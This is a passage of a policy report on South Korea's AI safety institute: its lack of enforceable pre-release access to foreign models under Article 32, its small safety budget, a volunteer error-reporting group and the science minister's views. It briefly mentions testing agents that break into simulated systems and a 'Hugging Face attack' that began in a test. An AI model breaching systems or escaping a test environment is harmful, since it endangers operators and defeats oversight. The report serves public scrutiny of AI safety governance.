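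The United States has secured more voluntary access. Perez recounts that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American AI safety institute in August 2024, and that by May 2026 its successor had similar arrangements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In June OpenAI delayed a model at the American government's request. South Korea has less influence over these companies, but it has a statute that covers them. A developer can currently refuse to give AISI access without breaching Article 32. The Assembly could amend the article to give AISI a right of access, similar to Perez's recommendation that supervisors and independent evaluators have enforceable access to evidence.

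Funding is a second limit. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures that Lee Ju-hee, a Democratic Party lawmaker, obtained from the ministry. The ministry's planned 2027 budget of 9.43 trillion won includes more than 6 trillion for AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion for AI safety and trust, a 224-fold difference.

The ratio overstates the gap, because safety testing needs far fewer expensive data centres and chips. The absolute figure is more worrying. Thirty billion won (about $20 million) has to pay for the whole field of AI safety and trust, and is one-seventh of the estimated cost of training a single model at the threshold. Testing is also getting more expensive. Kim explained that evaluators can no longer just ask a model questions. They have to watch an agent find a weakness, break into a simulated system and reach its goal, often many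 times over. These longer, repeated tests use more computation.

Kim wants specialist companies to do some of this testing, in fields such as dangerous chemicals or addiction among teenagers, with the institute helping them reach an international standard. The institute has also asked the government for a test facility that Korean companies could share, cut off from outside networks. Isolating the facility would be a sensible precaution after the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. But neither plan would allow inspection of a foreign developer's model without the developer's agreement.

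The institute is also seeking evidence from the public. On 12 November, the institute and the ministry launched a group of 80 volunteers who report AI errors and dangers. The institute checks their reports and shares them with the companies concerned. It plans to open a reporting portal in early 2027 at the earliest. Article 40 allows the ministry to investigate on the basis of a report, so the portal might eventually give it the grounds it needs, though volunteers are more likely to notice a bad answer from an AI system than a missing risk assessment.

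Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any developer has submitted results, because the ministry does not have to publish them. Kim's account of the institute's first two years describes several evaluations but no work on a file submitted under Article 32. This is only weak evidence that no files were submitted, because developers submit them to the ministry, which does not have to pass them on. An investigation or order would also have been unusual in 2026, because the grace period ruled out both except in cases of serious harm.

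### The minister's argument and the safety master plan

In September 2026 the heads of the leading American developers began to call for a slower pace. In an essay published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed placing evaluators inside the companies and coordinating checks on what new models can do. Perez reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day.

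Seoul Shinmun's *생명·안전 침해 땐 'AI 책임' 부과… "한국, 속도 늦출 여유 없다"* (2026) reported science minister Bae Kyung-hoon's view that developing AI responsibly mattered more than controlling its speed. According to the headline, South Korea had no room to slow down. The article also reported that the government was revising its guidelines on high-impact AI to clarify companies' duties.

Bae's argument is reasonable as industrial policy, since a pause in Korea would barely reduce the risks from models trained elsewhere. But it does not justify enforcing Article 32 lightly. Checking American developers' assessments would put no burden on Korean industry, and it is hard to see what "responsible development" means if nobody checks how developers behave.

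The government has promised a broader response in a national master plan for AI safety. 김 reported in September that the group helping to write the plan would review three draft strategies: building a national system for managing AI safety, strengthening the country's ability to deal with the risks of advanced AI, and making AI safe in daily life. Lee Jin-su, the ministry official in charge of AI policy, said the government had laid the foundations for balancing innovation and safety but now needed a stronger national capacity to respond to advanced AI.

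The group includes AISI, but the announcement did not mention civic groups, which is odd because the plan includes a strategy on citizens' daily lives.

There was no sign of a final text in the first days of December 2026, the month the ministry planned to finish it. The second strategy would be the obvious place to address the institute's lack of access to models before release, but the announcement mentioned neither that problem nor Article 32. A government plan cannot oblige a foreign developer to hand over a model, but it could commit the ministry to asking the Assembly for that power, fund AISI's closed test facility, or set an end date for the grace period.
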